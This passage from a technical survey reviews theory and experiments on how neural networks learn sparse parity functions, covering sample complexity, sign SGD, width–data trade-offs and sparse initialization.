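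The components can also be larger than single weights. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies a transformer circuit that continues repeated sequences and attributes its sudden formation to three interacting subcircuits.

### Flat landscapes without bad minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. A network on a long plateau may therefore look stuck in such a minimum when none exists. The result concerns tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines its inputs through a map that is linear in each input separately. Like the PolyNet, these networks multiply the results from separate parts of the input. They can represent the parity of all $n$ bits, for example as a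 binary tree of XOR gates.

Furman and colleagues prove that, for the squared loss and any target the network can represent, every local minimum is global if its weights are the smallest that produce the same output. From any other point that does not fit the target perfectly, there is a continuous path along which the loss never rises and eventually falls.

The path can be extremely flat, however. Furman and colleagues examine the point where every entry of every node's map equals $\tfrac12$. The network then assigns equal scores to odd and even for every input. Within a small distance $\delta$ of this point, the loss can fall by at most

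$$C\,\delta^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$. The exponent reflects the structure of the tree. Each of the $n/2$ lowest nodes reads two bits and, at this point, ignores both. The output can correlate with the full parity only if every one of these nodes changes, and the node at the top must change too, so the gain is a product of at least $n/2 + 1$ small numbers. For $n = 64$, halving the distance lowers the largest possible gain by a factor of $2^{33}$, or more than eight billion.

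The disjoint PolyNet has a milder version of the same flatness when its relevant weights are near zero, where the correlation loss is $-w^k$. For $k = 2$ the loss curves downward, but for $k \ge 3$ both the slope and the curvature are zero at $w = 0$. The exponent is the parity order, which can stay fixed as the input grows if the parity is sparse but grows with $n$ for the full parity.

Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from random weights passes near their flat point, or show how long it would stay there. Their guarantee about local minima depends on its assumptions, and they give examples in which bad minima appear without them. The guarantee is compatible with the statistical query bound, which limits what a learner can extract from imprecise gradients, because such a learner can make little use of a downhill path whose slope is smaller than the error in the gradient.

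## How samples and steps grow with input length and parity order

For a network whose width does not grow with the input length, the statistical query bound suggests a benchmark of about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Doubling the input length multiplies this benchmark by $2^{k-1}$, which is 4 for $k = 3$ and 32 for $k = 6$. Adding a relevant bit increases it more, by a factor of $n$. At $n = 100$, going from $k = 3$ to $k = 6$ raises the benchmark from ten thousand to ten billion examples.

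Proving that gradient training succeeds with so few examples is harder. The theorem by Barak and colleagues for ReLU networks uses more examples. Kou and colleagues reached the benchmark for every small $k$ by changing the network and the update rule, and Glasgow reached it for $k = 2$ with almost ordinary training. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues went below it with an extremely wide network in *Feature Learning via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2023). The table compares these results for uniformly random inputs, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target error.

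| Result | Parity order | Network | Training method | Width $r$ | Examples | Steps $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | Even $k$ | Two-layer ReLU | SGD with one very large first step | Exponential in $k$ | $n^{k+1}$ | $n$ |
| Barak and colleagues | Any $k$, one relevant bit per block | Disjoint PolyNet | SGD with one example per step | One product of $k$ sums | $n^{2k-1}$ | $n^{2k-1}$ |
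| Kou and colleagues | $k$ up to about $\sqrt n$ | Two-layer, $\sigma(z) = z^k$ | Sign SGD with a threshold | Exponential in $k$ | $n^{k-1}$ | Logarithmic in $n$ |
| Glasgow | 2 | Two-layer ReLU | Minibatch SGD | A power of $\log n$ | $n$ | A power of $\log n$ |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Any fixed $k$ | Two-layer, variant of tanh | Gradient descent with added noise | Exponential in $n$ | $n$ | Exponential in $n$ |

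The total in the first row is a batch size of about $n^k$ times about $n$ steps. The full version of the theorem, in the appendix of the paper by Barak and colleagues, requires about $n^2$ steps, which would bring the total to $n^{k+2}$. Both totals are larger than the proof needs, because only the first step requires the large batch. After that step, SGD trains only the output weights, and the convergence theorem for that stage holds for any batch size. A run that switched to single examples after the first step would need about $n^k$ examples in all, which is still $n$ times the benchmark.

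### How sign SGD saves the remaining factor

Kou and colleagues train neurons with the activation $z^k$ under the correlation loss. The first-layer weights start as random signs, and the output weights are random signs that stay fixed. Each step reduces every gradient entry $g_i$ to its sign, or to zero if the entry is small:

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,w_i - \eta\, s(g_i), \qquad s(g) = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(g) & \text{if } |g| \ge 0.1\,k!, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

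The factor $1-\eta$ is weight decay. At the start, the average gradient has size $k!$ on every relevant weight and is zero on every irrelevant one, so the threshold of $k!/10$ can separate the two groups once the batch is large enough.

The batch must be large enough to average out the noise in the gradient. The derivative of $(w \cdot x)^k$ is $k\,(w\cdot x)^{k-1}$, and $w \cdot x$ is typically about $\sqrt n$, so a single example produces gradient entries of order $n^{(k-1)/2}$. Averaging over $B$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt B$, so $B$ must be of order $n^{k-1}$ to bring the noise below a fixed threshold. For $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, the signal is 6 and the threshold is 0.6, while the gradient entries from a single example are typically about 520. About 750,000 examples bring the standard deviation of the noise down to the threshold, and keeping the noise in every entry below it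 takes several times more.

With such batches, training is nearly deterministic. In half of the neurons, the output weight equals the product of the signs of the $k$ relevant weights. In these neurons, the decay and the sign update cancel on the relevant weights, since $(1-\eta) + \eta = 1$, so those weights keep their initial values. The irrelevant weights receive no sign update, so each step multiplies them by $1-\eta$. After $(k+1)\ln n/\eta$ steps, they are smaller than $n^{-(k+1)}$ in magnitude.

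In the other half of the neurons, the update and the decay both push the relevant weights toward zero. The gradient shrinks along with these weights, and once it drops below the threshold, only the decay acts on them. The weights then keep shrinking toward zero without changing sign, and these neurons contribute almost nothing to the final network.

The surviving neurons add up to the parity. For $k = 2$, one neuron for each pattern of signs gives

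$$2\,(x_1 + x_2)^2 - 2\,(x_1 - x_2)^2 = 8\,x_1x_2 ,$$

and in general the $2^k$ patterns give $2^k\, k!$ times the label. In the PolyNet the relevant weights have to outgrow the rest. Here they never grow at all, and the network learns by losing the weights it does not need.

The threshold allows a smaller batch size than in the theorem for ReLU networks, because it removes the small errors in the irrelevant weights before they add up inside a neuron. Weight decay then removes the initial values in a logarithmic number of steps. The sign operation keeps all the updates the same size. Plain gradient descent would move different neurons at very different speeds, because each relevant gradient under $z^k$ is a product of $k-1$ weights. The output weights stay fixed, so training needs no second stage.

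Weight decay is standard in practice, and Kou and colleagues cite evidence that sign SGD behaves much like Adam when the step size or Adam's averaging parameters are small. They also prove a version of their result in which the output weights train at a lower rate. The threshold and the activation are unusual, and both depend on $k$, so the user has to know the parity order in advance. If the true order is larger than the exponent in the activation, the average gradient is zero on every weight. Kou and colleagues describe extending the result to ReLU or sigmoid activations as a challenge.

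The logarithmic factors are also large. The stated batch size contains the $(k-1)$-th power of one logarithm and the square of another. For $n = 100$, $k = 3$ and about a thousand neurons, the product of these factors is several hundred thousand, far more than $n^{k-1} = 10{,}000$. The theorem establishes how fast the data requirement grows, but not how many examples a network of this size would need.

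### Pairs of relevant bits

For $k = 2$, the benchmark is about $n$ examples. According to a comparison by Kou and colleagues, earlier proofs that matched it relied on infinite width or a width of $n^n$, while proofs for SGD at polynomial width required $n^2$ examples, no fewer than a fixed kernel needs.

In Glasgow's theorem, a network whose width can be as small as a power of $\log n$ learns from about $n$ examples, and SGD finishes within a constant times $\log n/\eta$ steps. The logarithm in the step count arises because the small random weights start near a saddle point, where the gradient nearly vanishes, and the neurons take time to grow away from it.

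This start also makes the proof difficult. Mean-field approximations, which replace a wide network with a smooth distribution of neurons, are reliable only for a bounded training time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. The time needed to leave the saddle point grows with $n$, so Glasgow follows individual neurons instead.

Unlike sign SGD, this training procedure does not depend on the coordinate system. The initial weight vectors point in uniformly random directions, and plain gradient updates rotate along with the data, so the result still holds if all the inputs undergo the same unknown rotation. Any algorithm with this property needs about $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Sign SGD updates each coordinate separately, and Kou and colleagues list data in an unfamiliar coordinate system as a possible weakness of their method.

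The theorem requires a very long input. Kou and colleagues read it as saying that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $n$ to be at least $\exp\left((1/\varepsilon)^C\right)$ for some constant $C$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that means $n$ above 22,000 if $C = 1$ and above $10^{43}$ if $C = 2$. Their own result requires only that $n$ exceed a multiple of $\log^2(r/\varepsilon)$.

### Few examples at exponential cost

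Suzuki and colleagues study mean-field Langevin dynamics, in which every gradient step on a very wide network also adds random noise to the weights. They prove that the exponent of $n$ in the number of examples needed does not depend on the parity order $k$. According to Kou and colleagues, about $n/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for any fixed $k$, but the width and the number of steps are both of order $e^n$.

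This is a much worse way to find the hidden set than exhaustive search. At $n = 50$, $e^n$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, while there are only 19,600 sets of three bits to test. The theorem matters for sample counts, because it shows that a gradient-trained network with enough neurons and time can learn from far fewer than $n^{k-1}$ examples. This is compatible with the lower bound by Singh and colleagues, which applies when sampling is the only source of error. Their bound requires the number of sufficiently different neurons times the number of fresh examples to reach about $n^{k-1}$, and an exponentially wide network can easily meet that requirement.

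Networks of ordinary size trained with added noise also show a fairly sharp threshold. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) trained networks on sparse parity with different dataset sizes and noise levels. The error on new examples dropped from high to low as the dataset grew or the noise shrank. A basic mean-field model predicted roughly when learning would begin, but it made the transition too gradual and overestimated the error beyond it. With one more set of parameters, the model reproduced both the position and the sharpness of the transition.

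In these runs, a moderate amount of noise reduced the number of examples the network needed to begin generalizing. This does not conflict with the finding that noise slows online training, because these networks learned from datasets of limited size.

### Small batches

The theorems that come closest to the benchmark all use large batches, of about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Batches in practice are much smaller. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which compares plain SGD with methods that modify the hidden layer's gradient, uses batches of 32 for parities with $(n,k)$ equal to $(400,2)$, $(100,3)$ and $(50,4)$. For $(50,4)$, $n^{k-1}$ is 125,000.

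Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that about $n^{k-1}$ steps are necessary and sufficient to learn a parity of order $k \ge 2$, even with small batches. The conjecture covers fully connected networks of polynomial size whose initial weights favor no direction, trained on the squared loss with fresh examples. With one example per step, the number of examples is also about $n^{k-1}$. They further conjecture that reusing examples would lower the number of distinct examples to about $n^{k/2}$.

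They prove a version for Gaussian inputs. The proof assumes a smooth activation, trains the two layers one after the other, and projects the weights back into a bounded region during training. Extending it to random bits may not be straightforward. According to Kou and colleagues, the same paper's lower bounds for correlational queries are of order $n^{k-1}$ for random bits but only $n^{k/2}$ for Gaussian inputs. The disjoint PolyNet theorem is the only proof in the table for random bits and a batch size of 1, and its exponent of $2k-1$ is about twice the conjectured one.

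The jump in difficulty between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ has influenced the design of a training method. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi et al., 2025) describes a task in which a language model reads $L$ random bits and writes $L$ pairs of bits. The model can choose the first bit of each pair freely. The second must equal the parity of that first bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. Each rule is a parity of order 3, which should take about $L^2$ examples to learn. Reinforcement learning does not avoid this difficulty, because a random output is correct with probability only $2^{-L}$.

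Amani and colleagues therefore reveal most of a correct answer and let the model write only the last pair. By trying both values of the free bit, the model can learn that this bit affects the parity. Two bits are then still unknown, and finding them should take only about $L$ examples. Once the model has mastered the last pair, the method reveals less of the answer.

They tested the idea with $L = 16$, a training set of 1,024 examples and a Llama model with about one billion parameters. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning stayed at a reward of 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting alone. With partial answers, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. The experiment does not test the exponent. The training set is larger than $16^2 = 256$, but smaller than $47^2 = 2,209$, the figure if one also counts the 31 output bits the model sees before its last one.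 Whether 1,024 examples should be too few depends on which bits one counts and on constants that the theory leaves open.

### Long parities

A scaling of $n^{k-1}$ is no longer polynomial when $k$ grows with $n$. The benchmark gives little information about the parity of all $n$ bits, but the bound by Shoshani and Shamir holds for each parity separately.

They study a two-layer ReLU network under the correlation loss, with Gaussian initial weights of standard deviation $s$. Each training step follows the exact average gradient and then adds fresh Gaussian noise, also with standard deviation $s$. A network that outputs zero has a loss of 0. A network that computes the parity has a loss of $-1$, and $k+1$ neurons with moderate weights are enough for that. For $n \ge 30$ and

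$$k \ge 72 \ln\big(5\,r\,n\,s^2\,(T+1)\big), \qquad k \ge 72 \ln(6\,r\,n\,s),$$

the loss after $T$ steps is within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero, with probability at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{\eta\sqrt T}{2s} + T + 2\right) e^{-k/18} .$$

At moderate noise levels and learning rates, this conclusion holds unless the number of steps, the width or the input length is exponential in $k$.

**Typical gradients are tiny.** The gradient consists of Fourier coefficients of the function $\mathbf{1}\{w \cdot x > 0\}$, which indicates whether a neuron is active. Shoshani and Shamir average the square of such a coefficient over Gaussian weights. A squared average is the average of a product over two independent strings $x$ and $x'$, so they can average over $w$ first. The probability that a random $w$ activates the neuron on both strings depends only on the angle between them. If $z_i = x_i x_i'$ and $\bar z$ is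 the mean of $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\hat h_w(S)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\chi_S(z)\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin \bar z\right)\right],$$

where $h_w$ is the indicator function.

The arcsine is a sum of powers of $\bar z$. A power lower than $k$ contains no product of $k$ different bits, so by orthogonality it contributes nothing. The $k$-th power contributes in proportion to $k!/n^k$. If $S$ contains all the bits, this ratio is roughly $e^{-k}$, and the contributions of higher powers are also exponentially small. Shoshani and Shamir derive their bound of $6e^{-k/4}$ this way.

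The same formula shows why Gaussian weights are adequate for short parities. For a fixed odd number of bits and large $n$, its leading term matches that of the squared coefficient for random-sign weights. At $n = 15$, a coefficient on three bits has a typical size of about 0.008 with either kind of weights. The coefficient on all 15 bits has a typical size of 0.105 with random signs and 0.0013 with Gaussian weights, which is about 80 times smaller.

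**Training becomes a random walk.** Some weight vectors have large gradients, such as the one with weight 1 on every relevant bit and 0 elsewhere. The proof therefore has to show that training doesn't reach such a vector, not just that gradients are small at the start.

Shoshani and Shamir compare the real run with an imaginary one that sets the gradient to zero whenever its length is at most $e^{-k/18}$. The noise added at each step makes the two runs almost impossible to tell apart. The imaginary run is a plain random walk until it reaches weights where the gradient is larger than this. The weights at each step of such a walk are Gaussian, so they have a large gradient with probability at most $e^{-k/18}$. The walk will therefore probably never reach such weights in $T$ steps, and it ends at random weights, whose correlation with the parity is negligible.

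The theorem's constants limit it to very long parities. For $k = 3$, the stated probability is negative for any number of steps, so the theorem is vacuous for the small instances that networks do learn. With only 1,000 steps, the probability can be positive only if $k$ is at least 125. With a width of 100, $n = 2{,}000$, $s = 1$ and a million steps, the first condition requires $k$ to be at least 1,990.

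The difficulty probably begins much earlier, because the bound $6e^{-k/4}$ is loose. For the coefficient on all 15 bits at $n = 15$, the bound is 0.14, while the formula gives an average of about 0.0000016.

The noise in this model is large, since every step perturbs the weights by as much as their initial size. The guarantee still holds for learning rates up to exponentially large in $k$, so raising the learning rate does not make the signal overcome the noise. Gaussian initialization matters more, because the proof requires the weights to stay close to evenly distributed over all directions.

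That dependence also limits the choice of loss. Under the squared loss, the neurons interact and the even distribution may be lost, so Shoshani and Shamir cover only a single ReLU neuron. For even $k \ge 4$, some setting of its weights lowers the squared loss from 1 to at most $1 - 1/(8k^2)$, but under noisy gradient descent the loss stays exponentially close to 1. They do not settle the case of whole networks under the squared loss, or that of ordinary SGD, whose noise depends on the current weights and varies by direction. They conjecture that long parities are hard for a very broad class of networks in these settings too.

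## Trading width against data, time and chance

The benchmark of about $n^{k-1}$ examples applies to networks whose width stays fixed as the input grows. A wider network can learn from less data. Edelman and colleagues extended the statistical query bound to show how far one resource can replace another. Their four resources are the number of parameters $p$ (weights and offsets), the number of training steps $T$, the precision of the gradients, and the probability $\delta$ that the random initial weights lead to success.

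In their setting, an adversary may shift every gradient entry by up to $\tau$ at every step. The label enters the gradient only through correlational queries, as it does under the squared loss, and the derivatives of the network's output are at most 1 in size. Suppose that

$$\frac{p\,T}{\tau^2} \le \frac{\delta}{2}\binom nk .$$

Then for some hidden set, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weights follow a path over the first $T$ steps that does not depend on the hidden set at all. Averaging over $m$ examples gives a precision of about $\tau^2 = 1/m$, up to logarithmic factors. A chance of success above $\delta$ therefore requires

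$$p\,T\,m \gtrsim \frac{\delta}{2}\binom nk .$$

The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one in which every label is zero. At the same weights, the two average gradients differ only by Fourier coefficients at $S$, one for each derivative of the output. By Parseval's identity, each squared coefficient, averaged over all possible hidden sets, is at most $1/\binom nk$. Summing over all $p$ parameters and all $T$ steps of the imaginary run gives at most $pT/\binom nk$. If this total is small compared with $\delta\tau^2$, then for at least one hidden set the adversary can usually cancel every difference, so the two runs coincide.

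For $n = 100$ and $k = 6$ there are about 1.19 billion possible sets, so the right-hand side is 596 million times $\delta$. With 1,000 examples, a network with 1,000 parameters (a width of about 10) needs at least 596 steps for certain success, or about 60 for a 10% chance. With 24,400 parameters and 24,400 examples, a single step would satisfy the bound.

Satisfying the bound does not guarantee success. On the much easier $(100,3)$-parity, networks of width 10 succeeded in only 6% of runs with 3,000 examples and 100,000 steps.

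Chance counts as a resource because a learner can restart. A method that succeeds one time in ten needs about ten runs, so it saves nothing overall if each run uses a tenth as much computation as a reliable one. The product of parameters, steps and restarts is roughly the total computation, so Edelman and colleagues read the bound as a limit on data times computation. Exhaustive search can divide its work in the same ways, by testing candidate sets one after another, testing many in parallel, or testing a random selection and risking missing the right one.

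Examples affect the bound only through the precision of each gradient, so the bound is the same whether training reuses a fixed set of 1,000 examples at every step or draws 1,000 fresh ones each time. In real training these are very different, because gradient errors average out over many steps only when the examples are fresh.

### Neurons that start with few inputs

Edelman and colleagues changed the initial weights to show that networks can make such trades. Their sparse initialization gives each first-layer neuron a weight of 1 on $s$ randomly chosen inputs and 0 on all the others. Training can then change every weight.

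Such a neuron begins as a majority vote over its $s$ active inputs, and its first gradient depends on how many relevant bits are among them. Suppose the active inputs are bits 1 to 5 and the loss is the correlation loss. If the hidden set is $\{2,4\}$, the earlier five-bit calculation applies unchanged, and the average gradient is zero on every inactive bit. If the hidden set is $\{2,9\}$, only bit 9 has a nonzero average gradient, which is as large as that of a relevant bit in the first case. If the hidden set is $\{8,9\}$, the average gradient is zero on every bit, because the label depends on two random bits outside the neuron's active inputs and no single input can cancel both.

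None of these gradients depends on $n$. A neuron that happens to contain all of $S$ needs about $s^{k-1}$ examples to identify it, not $n^{k-1}$. The chance that a random neuron contains all of $S$ is about $(s/n)^k$. For $n = 100$ and $k = 4$, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Active inputs $s$ | Chance of containing all of $S$ | Examples needed | Neurons per lucky one × examples |
|---|---|---|---|
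| 100 | Certain | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| 50 | 1 in 16 | 125,000 | 2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million |

The exact chances are somewhat lower, 1 in 17 for $s = 50$ and 1 in 18,700 for $s = 10$. A wide network trains many such random neurons on the same data, which is in effect a parallel search for a lucky one. Going from 50 active inputs to 10 reduces the data by a factor of 125 but requires 625 times as many neurons, so the product in the last column, $n^k/s$, rises fivefold.

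Edelman and colleagues turned this into a theorem for even $k$ and odd $s$ well above $k$. A two-layer ReLU network of width about $(n/s)^k$ learns the parity by full-batch gradient descent on a fixed dataset of

$$m \approx \left(\frac sk\right)^{k-1} n^2 \log n$$

examples, with 99% probability. The number of steps depends on the target error $\varepsilon$ and on $k$, but not on $n$. If $s$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the width does not grow with $n$ but the number of examples grows like $n^{k+1}$, apart from the logarithm. If $s$ stays constant, about $n^2 \log n$ examples are enough, but the width must grow like $n^k$.

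The factor $n^2$ comes from small errors in the irrelevant weights, as did the extra factor of $n$ in the theorem by Barak and colleagues. It is larger here because the proof allows for the worst case, in which all $n$ errors add up. Setting small gradient entries to zero would remove the factor. With it, the theorem improves on the benchmark of $n^{k-1}$ only for $k \ge 4$.

The theorem also requires $s$ to be at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the irrelevant active inputs leave noise in the neuron's output that shrinks only as $s$ grows. With the constants in the full proof, $s$ must be in the thousands for $k = 4$. The values 50 and 10 in the table illustrate the mechanism, but the theorem does not cover them.

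### Neurons that start with part of the answer

A neuron with fewer active inputs than relevant bits cannot contain all of $S$, but it can start with a correct part of it. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and a tiny positive weight on all the others. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are equal, they decide whether the neuron activates. If they differ, they cancel, and the majority of the remaining bits decides. The function that equals 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise is

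$$\frac{1 - x_a x_b}{2} ,$$

which already contains the product of the two bits. If both are relevant, the majority vote only has to supply the rest of the parity.

At $n = 101$ and $k = 4$, a neuron that starts with weights on only two inputs, both in $S$, has an average gradient of size 0.020 on each of the other two relevant bits, compared with 0.0004 for a neuron with equal weights on all 101 inputs. Because the signal is 50 times as strong, distinguishing it from sampling noise takes about 1/2,500 as many examples. About one random pair of inputs in 842 lies inside $S$, so a network of width 10,000 would contain about twelve such neurons.

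The tiny weights are necessary in this analysis because, with exact zeros and no offset, the average gradient for even $k$ and $s$ would vanish at the start.

Edelman and colleagues prove that, for even $k$ and even $s < k$, a width of order $(n/k)^s$ and about $(n/k)^{k-s-1}$ examples are enough for one gradient step to produce a good subnetwork, a small group of neurons that together approximate the parity. Compared with a dense start, this reduces the data by a factor of about $n^s$ and increases the width by the same factor.

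This theorem covers only one step, so it does not show that further training would select the good subnetwork. For that to happen, weight decay would have to remove the large initial weights on irrelevant inputs throughout the network without destroying the useful neurons. Edelman and colleagues conjecture that it does, based on their experiments.

They have no theorem for $s$ close to $k$. If $k$ is known, a network with $s = k$ and a width of about $n^k$ would probably contain neurons connected to exactly the relevant bits from the start, but a proof would still have to show that training picks them out. For the dense random weights used in practice, they expect training to search similarly among neurons, some with luckier initial weights than others. Proving this would require lower bounds on the Fourier coefficients of weighted majorities. The difficulty of obtaining such bounds also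 limits the theorem by Barak and colleagues.

### About 200,000 training runs

To test how ordinary training behaves, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on parities of order 3 and 4 with input lengths from 50 to 300. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 and the dataset size from 100 to a million examples, and also trained networks online. All runs used SGD with batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. A run counted as a success if its error on 10,000 new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. They ran each setting 50 times, for a total of about 200,000 runs that took roughly ten seconds each.

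They compared the usual uniform initial weights with sparse initialization at $s = 2$. The table shows the percentage of successful runs in some of these settings:

| Task, data and initial weights | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 | Width 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100,3), 3,000 examples, uniform | 6 | 2 | 26 | 56 | 96 |
| (100,3), 2,000 examples, uniform | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
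| (100,3), 2,000 examples, sparse | 2 | 6 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| (200,4), online, uniform | 0 | 2 | 12 | 56 | 98 |
| (300,4), online, uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (300,4), online, sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first row shows what Edelman and colleagues call a success frontier. With 3,000 examples, less than a third of the benchmark $n^{k-1} = 10{,}000$, a narrow network almost always fails and a very wide one almost always succeeds. Across the whole experiment, greater width never lowered the success rate by more than chance would explain. It also reduced the number of steps. Classical theory would suggest the opposite, because a larger network can fit more wrong explanations of the same data and has weaker guarantees, under the usual bounds, on its error on new examples.

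Sparse initialization helped most where ordinary training usually failed. On $(300,4)$-parity, which has 331 million candidate sets, networks with uniform weights almost never succeeded at any width, while sparse networks succeeded in every online run at widths of 3,000 and above. Two active inputs worked best in smaller tests, and Edelman and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why.

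More data did not always help. On $(200,3)$-parity at width 10,000 with uniform weights, every run succeeded with 20,000 examples, but only 2% did with 100,000. The success rate rose to 92% with a million examples and 100% in online training. At width 100,000, every run succeeded at all of these dataset sizes. Edelman and colleagues do not explain the dip, but they found that its position depends on the strength of weight decay. When the dataset was barely large enough for learning to succeed, training took many more steps, and some of these networks showed grokking.

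### How much is luck?

A smaller experiment tested whether a few neurons with favorable initial weights account for the network's success. Edelman and colleagues trained a sparse network of width 100 online on $(50,5)$-parity and kept only the five neurons with the largest weights after training. They reset these five to their original initial weights and trained them again on different random batches. The small network started with poor accuracy but improved quickly, while most five-neuron networks with new random weights did not. The design follows Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's 2018 "lottery ticket" experiments, in which small parts of a large network trained well on their own, provided they kept their original initial weights.

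The success rates suggest that lucky initial weights are only part of the explanation. For $k = 3$ and the correlation loss, a neuron with two active inputs has a nonzero average gradient on its input weights only if both inputs are relevant. At $n = 100$, this is true of one neuron in 1,650. About 45% of networks of width 1,000 contain at least one neuron with two relevant inputs, but only 6% of runs at this width succeeded with 2,000 examples. At width 3,000, about 16% of networks, or eight in 50, contain none, yet all 50 runs succeeded. One such neuron is therefore not enough, and a network can apparently succeed without any. Neurons that start without a useful signal may acquire one as sampling noise and the rest of the network move their weights.

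### Why extra width stops helping on easy tasks

These results seem to conflict with the earlier online experiments by Barak and colleagues, who increased the width up to three million on parities such as $(40,3)$ and found that the training time soon stopped falling. However, a different resource was scarce in each set of experiments.

For $(40,3)$-parity, the benchmark $n^{k-1}$ is 1,600 examples, or about 13 of the 128-example batches that Barak and colleagues used. Because each batch contained fresh data, even a neuron with ordinary initial weights soon received enough examples to detect the relevant bits. Training time then depended mostly on how fast the weights could grow. Extra width mainly shortened the slowest runs by making it less likely that all the neurons had poor initial weights.

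Training longer does not help in the same way with a fixed dataset, because the sampling error in the gradient at given weights stays at about $1/\sqrt m$ however many steps the network takes. If a neuron's Fourier gap is smaller than this error, more passes over the same examples will not reveal it unless the weights first move to where the gap is larger. Success then depends much more on having some neurons with unusually large gaps, which a wider network is more likely to contain.

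Width also helps in online training when the task is hard enough that a run with a step limit ends before a typical neuron has been trained on enough examples. On $(200,4)$-parity, 100,000 steps with batches of 32 provide 3.2 million fresh examples, fewer than $n^{k-1}$, which is 8 million. The success rate on this task rose from 0% at width 10 to 98% at width 100,000.

### Different neurons, not more neurons

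Parallel search works only if the neurons differ, because identical neurons have the same gap and need the same amount of data. The lower bound by Singh and colleagues therefore counts only sufficiently different neurons, using a quantity called effective width. This is the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums can approximate every neuron's output to within a chosen error, so a million identical neurons have an effective width of 1.

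Effective width matters for learning because the same weights determine a neuron's output and its gradient. Singh and colleagues prove that if $R$ functions are enough to approximate the outputs, then about $nR$ functions are enough to approximate all the gradient entries, provided that no weight is negative. By the same counting as in the statistical query bound, functions built from $nR$ others can correlate above $\tau$ with at most about $nR/\tau^2$ parities. To give every hidden set a detectable gradient, the network therefore needs

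$$\frac{nR}{\tau^2} \gtrsim \binom nk, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \gtrsim n^{k-1}\tau^2$$

for fixed $k$.

Singh and colleagues replace every weight by its absolute value before measuring the effective width, because the signs of the weights affect only the signs of the Fourier coefficients. A network whose initial weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, with no offsets, then has an effective width of 1 however many neurons it contains. Under this bound, making such a network wider cannot reduce the $n^{k-1}$ examples it needs. Sparse neurons with different active inputs remain different after their signs are removed, so adding more of them helps.

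The lower bound is nearly exact. Singh and colleagues show this by building a network from neurons that each read a pool of $s$ inputs. A neuron that misses exactly one relevant bit has a strong gradient on that bit, as the example with $\{2,9\}$ showed, so it is useful even though Edelman and colleagues count a neuron as lucky only if it contains all $k$ relevant bits. It is enough that, for every relevant bit, some pool contains the other $k-1$. About $(n/s)^{k-1}\log n$ well-chosen pools achieve this for every possible hidden set at once, and each neuron's gradient must be precise enough to detect a signal of size about $s^{-(k-1)/2}$.

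If the precision comes from averaging fresh examples, width times data is about $n^{k-1}$ for any pool size, apart from the logarithm. For $n = 100$ and $k = 4$, pools of ten inputs require about 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The construction that needs all of $S$ inside one neuron requires ten times as many neurons for the same data. However, the improved construction is less realistic, because the learner compares the gradients of all the pools with a fixed threshold and reads off the relevant bits, which ordinary gradient descent does not do.

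Without the step that removes signs, the proof gives a lower bound weaker by a factor of $n$. Singh and colleagues do not know whether a network could exploit this difference by carefully coordinating its neurons' signs.

In small experiments, they trained networks on parities of order $k = 3$ with $n = 5$ to $11$ input bits and estimated the effective width at every step. The total over the whole run grew roughly like $n^2$, as the theory suggests. But even at $n = 11$ there are only 165 candidate sets and 2,048 possible inputs. The estimates are also upper bounds, and may be well above the true values.

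In Singh and colleagues' runs with $n = 10$, networks with a larger average effective width fitted their training examples sooner. As effective width increased, the time networks took to learn to predict new examples first fell, then rose. Singh and colleagues suggest that when the neurons are very diverse, the output layer can fit the training examples before the first layer has found the relevant bits, which leaves too little error to train the first layer. Edelman and colleagues saw no such harm from width. The two findings are compatible because Singh and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights and the weight decay, not the number of neurons.

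### From parities to tables of data

Many practical datasets are tables in which each column has its own meaning, such as age or income. On such data, neural networks often do worse than random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Edelman and colleagues point out that sparse parity shares the features that make these datasets difficult for networks: each input has a separate meaning, many inputs are irrelevant, and the correct answer can change abruptly when one input changes.

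They therefore tried wide networks and sparse initialization on 16 classification tasks from a benchmark that Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues published in 2022. The tasks came from fields such as finance, health care and physics. The networks had one to three hidden layers, usually of 100 to 30,000 neurons each, and trained on as much as the full dataset or as little as a thousandth of it. They ran each setting 100 times.

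Wider networks were almost always more accurate. Sparse initialization helped on some tasks, especially with little data, and two active inputs were again better than four in nearly every case. With the full data, the best network had a lower median error than the best random forest on 7 of the 16 tasks and tied on one. The largest difference was on a forest cover dataset, where the network's error was 6.3% and the random forest's was 19.1%. Four of the seven wins were by less than one percentage point.

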